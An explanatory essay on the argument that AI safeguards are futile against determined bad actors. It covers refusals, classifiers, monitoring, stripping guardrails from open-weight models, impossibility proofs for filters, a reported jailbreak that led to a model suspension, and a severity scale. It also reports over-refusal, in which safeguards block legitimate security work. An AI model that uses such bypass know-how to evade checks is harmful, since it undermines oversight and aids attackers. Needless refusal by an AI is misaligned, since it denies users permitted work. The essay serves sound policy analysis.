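# The objection that bad actors will always get around AI safeguards

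## What does the objection say, and what is it aimed at?

Companies that build large AI models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, use safeguards, which are measures that make it harder to use a model for harm, such as making weapons, breaking into computer networks or spreading disinformation. Critics object that determined wrongdoers get past safeguards or switch to another model, so safeguards affect only honest users. This is a futility argument, an argument for dropping a measure because it won't change the outcome.

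People also make futility arguments about gun laws and welfare programmes. The AI version is harder to judge than to state, partly because "safeguards" covers several quite different things.

### The safeguards

The most familiar safeguard is the trained refusal. After its first round of training, a language model can readily give advice on dangerous substances or illegal firearms, so the developer trains it further to decline. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times report from May 2026, explains that the company usually shows the model thousands of requests it should not answer, and the model learns to recognise others like them. What it learns is stored in its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. This learning has gaps, and since late 2022 researchers have kept finding new jailbreaks, which are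 ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards exist to block.

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller, AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. It runs alongside the main model on the developer's servers, so the developer can retrain or tighten it without changing the main model. Someone has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. A strict setting catches more misuse but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests blocked by mistake or out of caution. In August 2026 a Slovene penetration tester, someone companies pay to attack their systems and find the holes, complained about this in a newspaper-style column, *Ali regulacija umetne inteligence bolj kot uporabnikom služi hekerjem?* (Does AI regulation serve hackers more than users?). He wrote that one leading developer had, by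 its own account, set its filters "conservatively" and was passing some queries to a weaker model.

Companies also monitor accounts over time, looking for suspicious patterns across many requests and banning customers who break the terms of service. According to The Spokesman-Review, this is how Anthropic discovered that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using its model, Claude, to try to infiltrate roughly 30 companies and government agencies. Monitoring is difficult because the volume of activity is enormous and companies are wary of banning legitimate customers.

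Some developers relax the rules for people who prove who they are. Anthropic, for example, has a verification programme for security professionals. According to *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), by Herman Õunapuu, a software engineer who blogs as techtipsy, applicants must wait several business days, give up any exemption from data retention, and submit an identity card or passport, and they may still be rejected.

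The bluntest of these measures is restricted access, where the developer does not offer the model to everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model that quickly finds software vulnerabilities, to a small number of organisations. OpenAI later said that it would share similar technology with only a limited group of partners. Governments can also restrict access, as the US government did when it imposed temporary limits on a later Anthropic model and then lifted them, according to IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*

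Developers combine these imperfect measures so that an attacker must get past all of them, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. Anthropic spokesperson Paruul Maheshwary told the New York Times that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others".

Most of these safeguards depend on users reaching the model through the developer. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run or alter them outside the developer's control. The weights keep the model's trained refusals, but people can remove them in minutes, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). A developer can publish a classifier alongside the model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to turn it on. The developer can't monitor these users, ban them or check their identities, and can no longer restrict access once the weights are published. The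 objection is therefore much stronger against open-weight models than closed ones, and critics often use evidence about open-weight models to argue about closed ones.

### The objection in its holders' words

Õunapuu wrote his post, dated 19 November 2026, after a bad day at work. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, but then a safeguard halted the job. "You know who don't need to ask for approval? Criminals," he wrote. He argued that they use models without safeguards: "Bad actors reach their goals with or without your 'safe' models." An open-weight model, GLM 5.3, then confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it.

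In the post, he also points out that nobody asks for his passport when he buys a knife, and he suspects that Anthropic would like regulators to keep its competitors out. These complaints are about proportion and motive. They aren't part of the futility argument, because they would be just as strong if safeguards stopped every criminal.

The Slovene penetration tester reaches nearly the same conclusion. He writes that safeguards failed to hinder Chinese intelligence, yet they reliably stop him when he wants to analyse a vulnerability in order to patch it. A criminal whom one model refuses goes to another, or keeps trying until the filter no longer detects the attack. He calls this collective punishment because it restricts everyone for the sake of a few people it doesn't stop.

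The security researcher Joshua Saxe makes a more careful version of the objection in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He argues that open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, and that attackers can make open models more useful than closed ones by removing the safety training and adding training of their own. He concludes that developers should make frontier cybersecurity capabilities widely available, but "with monitoring, abuse detection, and rapid response". One of his reasons is that attackers are unlikely to rely much on closed models, where dedicated teams would watch and block them. Saxe therefore accepts that one safeguard, monitoring, keeps attackers away, and he objects to measures that keep good tools from defenders.

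Many specialists accept the objection's premises without concluding that safeguards are pointless. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also runs the AI security company Gray Swan, told the New York Times that "determined individuals can bypass them, sometimes without significant effort". Jeff Crume, an engineer at IBM, goes further and calls the effort a losing battle that will always be one, but his next sentence is "It doesn't mean that it's not worth fighting." One could discount their enthusiasm for carrying on, since both men make a living from security. But whoever makes the argument, it doesn't follow logically that a losing battle isn't worth fighting.

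### Four claims that usually arrive together

The objection runs together claims about different things, and they need different evidence.

Evasion is the claim that people can bypass every safeguard. It has the best support of the four claims, and computer scientists have offered mathematical proofs of it for some kinds of safeguard. It does not specify how many people will find a way past, how long they will need, or whether anyone will catch them.

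Substitution is the claim that wrongdoers will switch from a guarded model to an unguarded one. Criminologists call this displacement. The claim holds only to the extent that the other model is good enough for the purpose and the wrongdoer can run it. Õunapuu's case is clearly substitution rather than evasion, because the safeguard stopped him, a senior engineer, and he then went elsewhere. He was not trying to defeat it, though a criminal might have. A critic can fairly reply that each wrongdoer needs only one of the two routes, so evasion and substitution together are stronger than either alone. TWiT's *The Truth About AI Guardrails* combines them in saying that malicious use "will always migrate to open models or workarounds", but the page is an AI-generated summary of an interview with a pseudonymous jailbreaker and is weak evidence.

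The Chinese hacking campaign shows why the two should be kept separate. The Slovene column appears to refer to the same campaign when it says that safeguards did not delay the attackers for a moment. That is a fair point about refusals. But the hackers had not switched to another model. They were using a closed model monitored by the company that ran it, and the company found them. Presumably they thought Claude was worth the risk of being caught.

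Diffusion is the claim that the capability will eventually spread, whatever anyone does. The Irish Times reports that open models have historically caught up with the leading closed ones within six to twelve months, and Saxe's estimate is shorter. In its strongest form, the claim implies that a safeguard is useful only for a limited time. People draw opposite lessons from this about what to do in the meantime. In a short forum post, *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) assumes that someone will eventually crack an open equivalent of today's best models, "be it in 2 years or 7". He takes this as a reason to put more effort into safety now, since nobody can recall a dangerous capability after its release.

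The last claim is that only honest users bear the burden of safeguards. Honest users do bear some of it, as the examples of the engineer and the penetration tester show. But the claim also implies that wrongdoers bear none, which is false if getting past safeguards takes time, money or skill, or carries a risk of being caught. The claim therefore assumes that safeguards do not hinder wrongdoers, so a critic cannot use it to prove that.

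### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in full, with the claims in their strongest form, the objection goes like this:

1. A determined person can get past any safeguard (evasion).
2. A person who does not get past it can use an unguarded model instead (substitution).
3. Where unguarded models still fall short, they will soon catch up, whatever any developer does (diffusion).
4. So wrongdoers will do as much harm with safeguards in place as without them.
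5. Safeguards burden honest users (cost).
6. Developers should drop any measure that burdens people and prevents no harm.
7. So developers should drop safeguards.

Claim 7 follows from claims 4, 5 and 6, and claim 6 is hard to dispute. The problem is in the step to claim 4.

To get from what people can do (premises 1 and 2) to what they will do (premise 4), the critic has to assume that every wrongdoer is determined, or that evasion and substitution are so easy that determination hardly matters. Premise 3 also conflicts with premise 4. If unguarded models will soon catch up, they have not caught up yet, and until they do, a wrongdoer who substitutes one gets less than he wanted. A critic who needs premise 3 has therefore conceded that premise 4 is false for now, at least for the most capable models.

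What the evidence for evasion and substitution directly supports is weaker: some wrongdoers will get through. A little notation shows how far that is from the conclusion. Let H₀ be the expected harm without a safeguard and H₁ the expected harm with it, and let C be everything the safeguard costs, including the harm that follows when defenders cannot do their work. Dropping the safeguard is the better choice when

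H₀ − H₁ < C.

"Some will get through" means that H₁ is greater than zero, which is compatible with a reduction, H₀ − H₁, of almost any size. To conclude that the safeguard should be dropped, the critic also needs the premise that the reduction is zero or that the safeguard's drawbacks outweigh it.

Under a standard of absolute prevention, a safeguard succeeds only if nobody ever gets past it, so a single jailbreak is enough to establish the objection without any further premise. Under a standard of risk reduction, a safeguard succeeds if the expected harm it prevents outweighs its drawbacks. Critics rarely say which standard they have in mind. Developers seem to favor risk reduction. The Spokesman-Review reports that they leave some known loopholes open because they judge that closing them would also hamper the people who defend networks.

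The missing premise is factual, and whether it is true may depend on the safeguard, the type of harm and the skill of the person attempting it. Locks, vaccines and other imperfect barriers give some idea of what to expect, and there is now direct evidence on AI models. Whether the objection holds depends on the evidence about how much safeguards reduce harm and how large their drawbacks are.

### Futility, perversity and jeopardy

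The economist Albert Hirschman thought that arguments against reform came in three stock forms. Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture drawn from the book he published in 1991 as *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, traced them from the French Revolution to the modern welfare state. The futility thesis holds that attempts at change will "simply fail to 'make a dent'" (*The Rhetoric of Reaction*, quoted in Memex's *Reactionary rhetoric*). The perversity thesis holds that a reform worsens the condition it sets out to cure. The jeopardy thesis holds that a reform is not worth making because it endangers some earlier accomplishment.

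All three arguments appear in the dispute over AI safeguards, and the notation above shows how they differ. Futility means that H₀ − H₁ is zero, because bad actors reach their goals regardless. Perversity means that it is negative, because the safeguard increases harm. Someone making a jeopardy argument can accept that the safeguard reduces harm and still object to what is lost, for instance when a passport check erodes the privacy that people had in using ordinary software.

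A policy cannot both have no effect and make things worse. Hirschman remarked that it is "difficult to argue at one and the same time" for futility and perversity, and he thought that different critics generally made the two arguments. But Cass Sunstein, in an essay on Hirschman for The New York Review of Books, pointed to American opponents of gun control, who contend both that restrictions will increase violence and that they will have essentially no effect. Writers also disagree about which argument comes first. On Hirschman's account, as Shorten (2015) summarises it in *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, futility comes first and the others replace it when it fails to persuade. The critic David Auerbach, on his blog Waggish, sees futility as the fallback when the more dramatic charges have failed.

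Õunapuu's post argues both that safeguards are futile and that they backfire. He writes that bad actors reach their goals with or without safe models, and then adds, "Congratulations, Anthropic, you've made the world an unsafer place." If both sentences describe the same effect, they contradict each other. A better reading is that safeguards leave attackers where they were (futility) but leave defenders worse off, so total harm goes up (perversity). Saxe's argument has a similar structure, which is coherent but requires evidence about both attackers and defenders. If safeguards slow down even some attackers, the critic has to show that the harm to defenders outweighs that benefit, which is the same comparison anyone else assessing safeguards has to make.

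Shorten also says that a reform cannot logically be ineffective and also jeopardise other ends. That seems too strong, because a measure can miss its target completely and still do damage. Critics of AI safeguards allege this when they call safeguards both futile and harmful. They have good reason to make both claims. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, observed that the claim that an action will have no important consequences is a rather weak reason not to perform it. A useless safeguard that did no harm could stay, so the objection needs premise 5 to justify removing safeguards.

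Hirschman also hints at why people argue that a measure is futile when an argument about its cost might be easier to defend. He said in the lecture that weighing costs against benefits normally involves a difficult and subjective comparison of unlike things, so it is less convincing than a demonstration that a change achieves nothing. Showing that there is no benefit also removes the need to estimate its size.

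None of this refutes the objection. Labeling an argument "futility" only classifies it, and arguments of that kind are sometimes right. Dunn argued in his review of the book that the effective way to undo such an argument is to show that it is fallacious or does not fit the case, and that these same arguments "may sometimes convey warnings of the greatest practical urgency". A hostile review in Chronicles also insisted that the theses have a basis in reality. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) concludes that evidence sometimes supports the three theses but that they are often "evidence-free speculations", so each case still has to be checked. The political scientist Jennifer Hochschild reassessed the book after a quarter of a century in *How History Has Proven Albert Hirschman's Insight to Be Essential but Also Wrong* (2018).

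Hirschman would have agreed with much of this. In a footnote to the lecture, he says that the arguments are not exclusive to reactionaries, and that any group out of power will use them against whoever is governing. His book has a chapter on the matching habits of reformers, such as claiming that disaster is upon us and that we must act now, whatever the consequences. Supporters of AI safeguards can fall into that habit too.

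Looking back on the book in The American Prospect, Hirschman advised reformers to take the standard objections seriously. As an example, he described a memorandum that an economist circulated when American officials were considering whether to deduct child support directly from absent fathers' wages. It gave a long list of things that might go wrong, such as fathers taking jobs off the books or moving to another state under a new identity. Hirschman thought such a list was worth having, but he wrote that picturing these reactions "says, of course, very little about their likely incidence". A list of jailbreaks likewise shows that people can get around a safeguard, but someone still has to count how many do.

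## If no safeguard can be perfect, what follows?

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically something close to the critic's claim that a sufficiently determined person can get past any safeguard. Each proof depends on assumptions that a one-line summary leaves out, and the researchers don't conclude that safeguards are pointless.

### Proofs that a filter must fail somewhere

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), extends a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to AI guardrails. Gödel proved in 1931 that any finite, consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev treats a safeguard as a similar set of rules. An organisation has a policy about which prompts are unacceptable, and a "checker" enforces it by verifying proofs of statements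 about those prompts. He assumes at first that prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited.

The proof uses a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It concerns the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n", where n is a fixed number. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true of infinitely many of them. A program can search through all possible proofs until it finds one of these statements that the checker accepts, and then output the prompt that statement is about. Apart from some fixed text, this program contains only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down, so for large n the program is much shorter than n. If it ever output a prompt, a program shorter than n would have produced a prompt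 that was proved to require a longer one. So the search never succeeds, and the checker can't confirm the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof in his preprint doesn't quite establish this. It relies on a statement about the length of programs that the checker can't confirm, and a filter doesn't need to confirm that statement to decide whether a prompt is harmful. A filter that blocked every prompt would be just as unable to confirm such statements, yet no prompt would evade it. The conclusion may well be true anyway. Vassilev also argues informally that human language offers endless ways to disguise a request, while any set of rules for detecting disguised requests is finite. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's paper in May 2026, after peer review.

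Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, reach a similar conclusion in a way that is easier to check. Their paper is version 0.1 of a preprint, dated 5 November 2026, and has not been peer reviewed. It concerns a model's outputs rather than its prompts. They define a guard as any program that examines each output and either blocks or passes it. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A guard can easily meet either condition alone, by blocking everything or passing everything.

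There is a proof that, if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a text breaks the policy. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable because a program can search for them. A ban on programs that do something harmful when run is undecidable. This follows from Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish.

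A program could carry out a long calculation and then delete a hospital's records, so that it does harm only if the calculation finishes. A guard that judged every program of this kind correctly could tell whether any given calculation will finish, which Turing proved no program can do. Every guard for a policy that forbids harmful programs therefore gets infinitely many outputs wrong. If it lets nothing forbidden through, it must block infinitely many permitted outputs, and if it blocks nothing permitted, it must let through infinitely many forbidden ones.

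Neither proof considers how much computation a filter needs, and in practice a filter has to use less than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that there are models for which no significantly faster filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones, because working out what the prompt asks for takes more computation than the filter has available. The result depends on standard but unproven assumptions from cryptography, and on a model that the researchers construct for the purpose. They concede that this model's behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived-looking weaknesses have turned into real ones before, citing a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that cost its victims more than 60 million dollars. ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, published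 the work in 2026 as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

These results are about idealised systems, and as a matter of logic they don't rule out a perfect safeguard for real models, which accept and produce texts of limited length. There are only finitely many such texts, so someone could in principle list them all with the right decision beside each one, and a guard could look them up. Amer and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't apply to a model with a maximum output length. Vassilev offers a separate proof for prompts of limited length, but it's hard to see how any logical barrier could survive there.

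A practical barrier remains. Vassilev points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that a modern model can accept. Franco and Gershenson (2026) study agents, which are models that can run programs and use other software tools. Their unreviewed preprint, *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, proves that no algorithm can predict in general whether an agent will run a dangerous program. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can answer the question, but the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve.

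The critic's first premise, that every safeguard can be bypassed, therefore holds up well for filters that judge a text by its meaning or effects, if they must also let every harmless text through. It's less secure for other safeguards, and it isn't a theorem about safeguards in general. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a given list of actions if it observes every action of a running program and can stop each one. But someone has to name the harmful actions in advance, and some harmful programs take only steps that look ordinary individually.

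### How many, how hard and by whom

These proofs establish that errors exist, but not how common they are, how hard they are to find, or who will find them. Vassilev notes that his proof doesn't show attackers how to construct a prompt that works.

A safeguard can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely. Amer and colleagues illustrate this with a simple guard built on a finite set of texts, chosen to account for all but one in a million of the outputs a model produces in ordinary use. The guard passes the permitted texts in that set and blocks everything else. Nothing forbidden gets through, and the chance that it wrongly blocks a permitted output is less than one in a million. It is still wrong about infinitely many texts, but almost none of them will ever be seen. The example shows only that an infinite number of errors implies nothing about the error rate. It doesn't provide a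 general method for building such a guard, and none exists, because someone first has to sort the texts in the set correctly.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, another unreviewed preprint, proves a related theorem about a gatekeeper that decides which programs an AI system may run. He then ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs to see how often the problem arose, and describes the problem as "adversarial rather than typical". This gives the objection some support, because attackers don't pick their prompts at random, and an average error rate is a poor guide to how often people who look for errors will find them.

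Amer and colleagues deal with attackers separately. Suppose that a fraction α of the uses of a model come from adversaries, that an adversary gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and that each such output does at least λ of harm. The expected harm per use is then at least

α × σ × λ,

however well the guard performs for everyone else. To keep things simple, suppose also that each success does exactly λ of harm and that without a guard every attempt would succeed. Expected harm without the safeguard, H₀, is then αλ, and expected harm with it, H₁, is ασλ. The reduction is

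H₀ − H₁ = α(1 − σ)λ.

The proofs show that, for a policy like the ban on harmful programs, no guard can keep σ at zero against every adversary and still pass every harmless output. They are compatible with a σ of 0.9, where the safeguard prevents a tenth of the harm, and with a σ of 0.001, where it prevents nearly all of it. The reduction is smaller than the formula suggests if people who fail use another model, but theorems about filters don't address that. The proofs also don't cover what happens after a bypass, such as whether the company notices and closes the account.

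Under a standard of absolute prevention, a filter that stops one attacker in ten and a filter that stops 999 in a thousand both fail, and there is no reason to prefer either. The difference between them is most of what matters if the standard is risk reduction instead. Absolute prevention also ignores what a filter blocks by mistake, so a guard that blocks every output would meet the standard even though it makes the model unusable.

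The researchers themselves recommend continuing to work on safeguards, but promising less. In a NIST announcement, Vassilev calls for teams that constantly search for new adversarial prompts, continuous updates to the guardrails, and systems that limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He wants to reach the point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe by themselves, so developers also need to work on the model's internals.

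Amer and colleagues want policymakers to stop demanding that a system never produce a certain kind of harmful output, because nobody can meet that demand exactly just by inspecting outputs. They prefer a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. They also agree with the critics that blocking outputs has consequences. A security tool might withhold the unfamiliar approach that someone needs to recognise a vulnerability, and nobody can assume that such losses are harmless because the filter erred on the side of caution. But Amer and colleagues call it a moral failure to use the impossibility of perfect guardrails as an excuse for giving up responsibility.

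### The nirvana criticism

The economist Harold Demsetz described the underlying mistake in his 1969 article *Information and Efficiency*. He criticized economists who showed that a market fell short of some ideal and concluded that the government should step in, without asking whether the government would do better. Demsetz called this the nirvana approach because it compares an existing arrangement with an unattainable ideal. He thought economists should compare real, imperfect arrangements with one another.

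Ideally, an AI model would help every honest user and no wrongdoer, but no developer has that option. A developer can release a model with safeguards, release it without them, offer it to a small group, or not release it at all. Someone who wants to drop the safeguards has to argue that releasing the model without them would be better than releasing it with them. A successful bypass doesn't establish this, because it shows only that releasing the model with safeguards falls short of the ideal.

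Demsetz's criticism rebuts a bad argument against safeguards, but it isn't an argument for adopting any particular one. Supporters of safeguards can be tempted to forget this. The fact that nothing is perfect can be used to defend bad safeguards as well as good ones. A classifier that stopped two attackers in a hundred and blocked half of all legitimate security work would also be "imperfect, like everything else", but it would probably compare badly with the real alternatives.

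Not every critic makes the nirvana mistake. Saxe, for example, compares two real policies when he argues that developers should make cybersecurity capabilities widely available and watch for abuse. He may be wrong about which does more good, but pointing out that no safeguard is perfect wouldn't answer him.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government responded to a single bypass by forcing the model off the market, the opposite of the critics' reaction. Most of the technical details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the bypass look minor.

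Anthropic released two models on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. At the launch, the company said that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible. By coincidence, NIST announced Vassilev's proof on the same day.

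Three days later, the Commerce Department, of which NIST is a part, issued an export control directive requiring Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The directive arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute or so, and it stopped answering him at 9:59 that evening.

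The cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials, including the Treasury Secretary, that the researchers had obtained information useful for cyberattacks. It was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider.

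Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that the bypass was narrow and the results trivial. The demonstration the company reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Testers had found no universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, in thousands of hours of work before release, but Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. Its strategy was to confine attackers to narrow jailbreaks, make universal ones very expensive to produce, and monitor use closely enough to shut down successful attacks quickly. It wrote that a standard of recalling any model with one narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

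The government explained its reasons in much less detail. Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The clearest public reasons came from David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, in a post quoted by IBTimes UK. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had come forward with a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or remove the model. Sacks wrote that "Dario refused," and thought it inconsistent for a company that stresses safety to dismiss a jailbreak as not serious.

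If Sacks is right, the government's position was less absolute than Anthropic made it sound, because it was asking the company to fix a known hole or withdraw the product, rather than to have no holes at all. His account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. The company's statement doesn't mention any offer to let it fix the problem first, and IBTimes UK cites a source familiar with the company who said Anthropic had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

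Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. In its later post, it acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had left out. It said that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, and Kimi K2.7, from another developer. If so, the bypass barely increased an attacker's chance of causing harm.

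There is little independent evidence on this. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is Anthropic's account of their view. Press coverage such as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* relies on the company's post for the technical findings.

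The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Whatever standard officials had in mind on 12 June, by 30 June they did not require the safeguard to stop every attempt, even with the one technique that everybody knew about.

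### When one success would be too many

Someone might argue from a single bypass that the model should be withdrawn, or that the safeguard should be dropped. These policies are opposites, but a person making either argument assumes that any imperfect safeguard is a failure. They don't ask what the bypass lets people do that they couldn't do before, how many people could use it, or what the downsides of the alternative would be.

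The argument for withdrawal is easier to repair. If a single success could cause a catastrophe, λ is so large that even a very small σ leaves more expected harm than anyone should accept. A developer or a government could then reasonably insist on near-perfect safeguards and withhold the model until it has them. This is still risk reduction, so it depends on the bypass actually giving access to something catastrophic. It doesn't support dropping safeguards, because the worse a single success would be, the more it matters to prevent even some of them.

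If Anthropic's tests are right, the reported bypass of Fable 5 wasn't a case of this kind, because anyone could have got the same results elsewhere. But on 12 June officials didn't have the results of two weeks of joint review. They knew that Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous to offer to the public without safeguards, and that somebody had got past those safeguards within days of the release. A minor bypass can be evidence that a worse one is possible. A suspension can also be reversed, while the damage from a successful attack on a bank or a power grid may be permanent. Sacks gave none of these reasons, but they make a respectable case for a short suspension while someone finds out how bad the problem is.

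The case against suspensions is that they do harm too. In reply to the argument that any possibility of an unsafe outcome is intolerable when the stakes are high enough, Amer and colleagues say the same concern must extend to what a restriction withholds, since a missing warning or remedy can also be dangerous. For 18 days, people who might have used Fable 5 to find and fix flaws in their own software had to use something else. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities for attackers, those models could also find them for defenders, so the loss for routine work was probably limited. The loss would have been greater for the partners who were using Mythos 5.

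### Grading bypasses by degree

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way of saying how serious a bypass was. After the suspension, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that he already has. The top score of 4 is for results at the level of a human expert, or results that greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses them.
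- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets 0.

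The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level but not lower it, such as when a narrow technique exposes a critical flaw in widely used software, or when the developer can't close the hole quickly. That discretion makes up for a weakness in adding scores together, since a jailbreak that works only once can still do great damage if used in the right place.

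Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have rated as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects the flaw. The scale measures a failure against what people could really do otherwise, which is close to what Demsetz asked of economists.

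The company has drawn up a scale on which the bypass that took its own model offline would apparently rate zero. Uplift is still the right thing to measure, but that rating is a reason to want somebody other than the developer to do the scoring. A decision about a safeguard also requires estimates of how many people will try to get around it and how much a tighter filter would hinder honest users, and the scale provides neither. And because the scale measures each jailbreak against whatever else is available, a jailbreak's rating will fall as open-weight models improve, even if nobody has fixed it.

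## How can a barrier that some people get past still reduce harm?

Anthropic's severity scale leaves out the people who try to get past a safeguard. A simple model shows why their number and persistence matter so much.

### Attempts, success and damage

The expected harm from one kind of misuse in a year is

number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage of each success.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply a version of this to nine kinds of cyberattack. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one attacks, giving four factors to estimate. Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one kind of attack, and language models prompted to simulate experts supplied the rest. In seven of the nine cases, the estimated total risk was higher when attackers used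 the AI of the time than when they used little or none. No single factor explained the increase. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

Murray and colleagues argue that developers usually test whether a model has some dangerous capability and add safeguards if it does, but nobody measures the risk itself, so "we cannot know by how much mitigations reduce risk". This criticism applies to both sides of the dispute over whether safeguards are futile.

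Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the harm, and none of them has to reach zero. An identity check might deter some people from trying, which lowers the number of attempts. A classifier might make people give up halfway, which lowers the chance of success. Monitoring might cut an attack short and limit the damage.

Most safeguards do these things by making evasion take more time, money and skill and carry a greater risk of being caught. A person's chance of getting past a guard, the σ in Amer and colleagues' formula, depends on how these demands compare with what that person is prepared to spend and risk, which varies enormously from person to person.

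### A thousand would-be misusers

Suppose that 1,000 people would like to use a model for some harmful task. Of these, 950 are casual and will spend 20 hours on it, on average, before they give up. The other 50 are determined and will spend 2,000 hours on average, about a year of full-time work. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Patience also varies within each group. If it follows an exponential distribution, the share of a group still willing to carry on after t hours is e^(−t/m), where m is the group's average patience in hours. Many people then give up early, and a few last much longer than average.

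The task takes 10 hours without safeguards and 40 with them, because everyone has to spend 30 extra hours getting around them. Anyone willing to spend 40 hours still succeeds, as the critic says.

| Group | Finish without the safeguard | Finish with it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 casual | 576 | 129 | 78% |
| 50 determined | 49.8 | 49.0 | 1.5% |
| All 1,000 | 626 | 178 | 72% |

The safeguard multiplies the number of people in each group who finish by e^(−30/m), so its effect depends only on how the extra 30 hours compare with m, the group's patience in hours. Thirty hours is more than most casual misusers will spend on the whole project, but it is a small delay for someone who has set aside a year. The safeguard would have to add nearly 1,400 hours to halve the number of determined people who finish.

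Whether this is a good safeguard depends on who causes the harm. If every success does the same damage, harm falls by 72%. If a determined person does 10 times as much damage as a casual one, it falls by 42%, and if they do 100 times as much, it falls by only 9%. If determined people do all the damage, harm falls by 1.5%, and for practical purposes the critic is right about this safeguard. Harassment and petty fraud are probably closer to the first case, and espionage by governments closer to the last.

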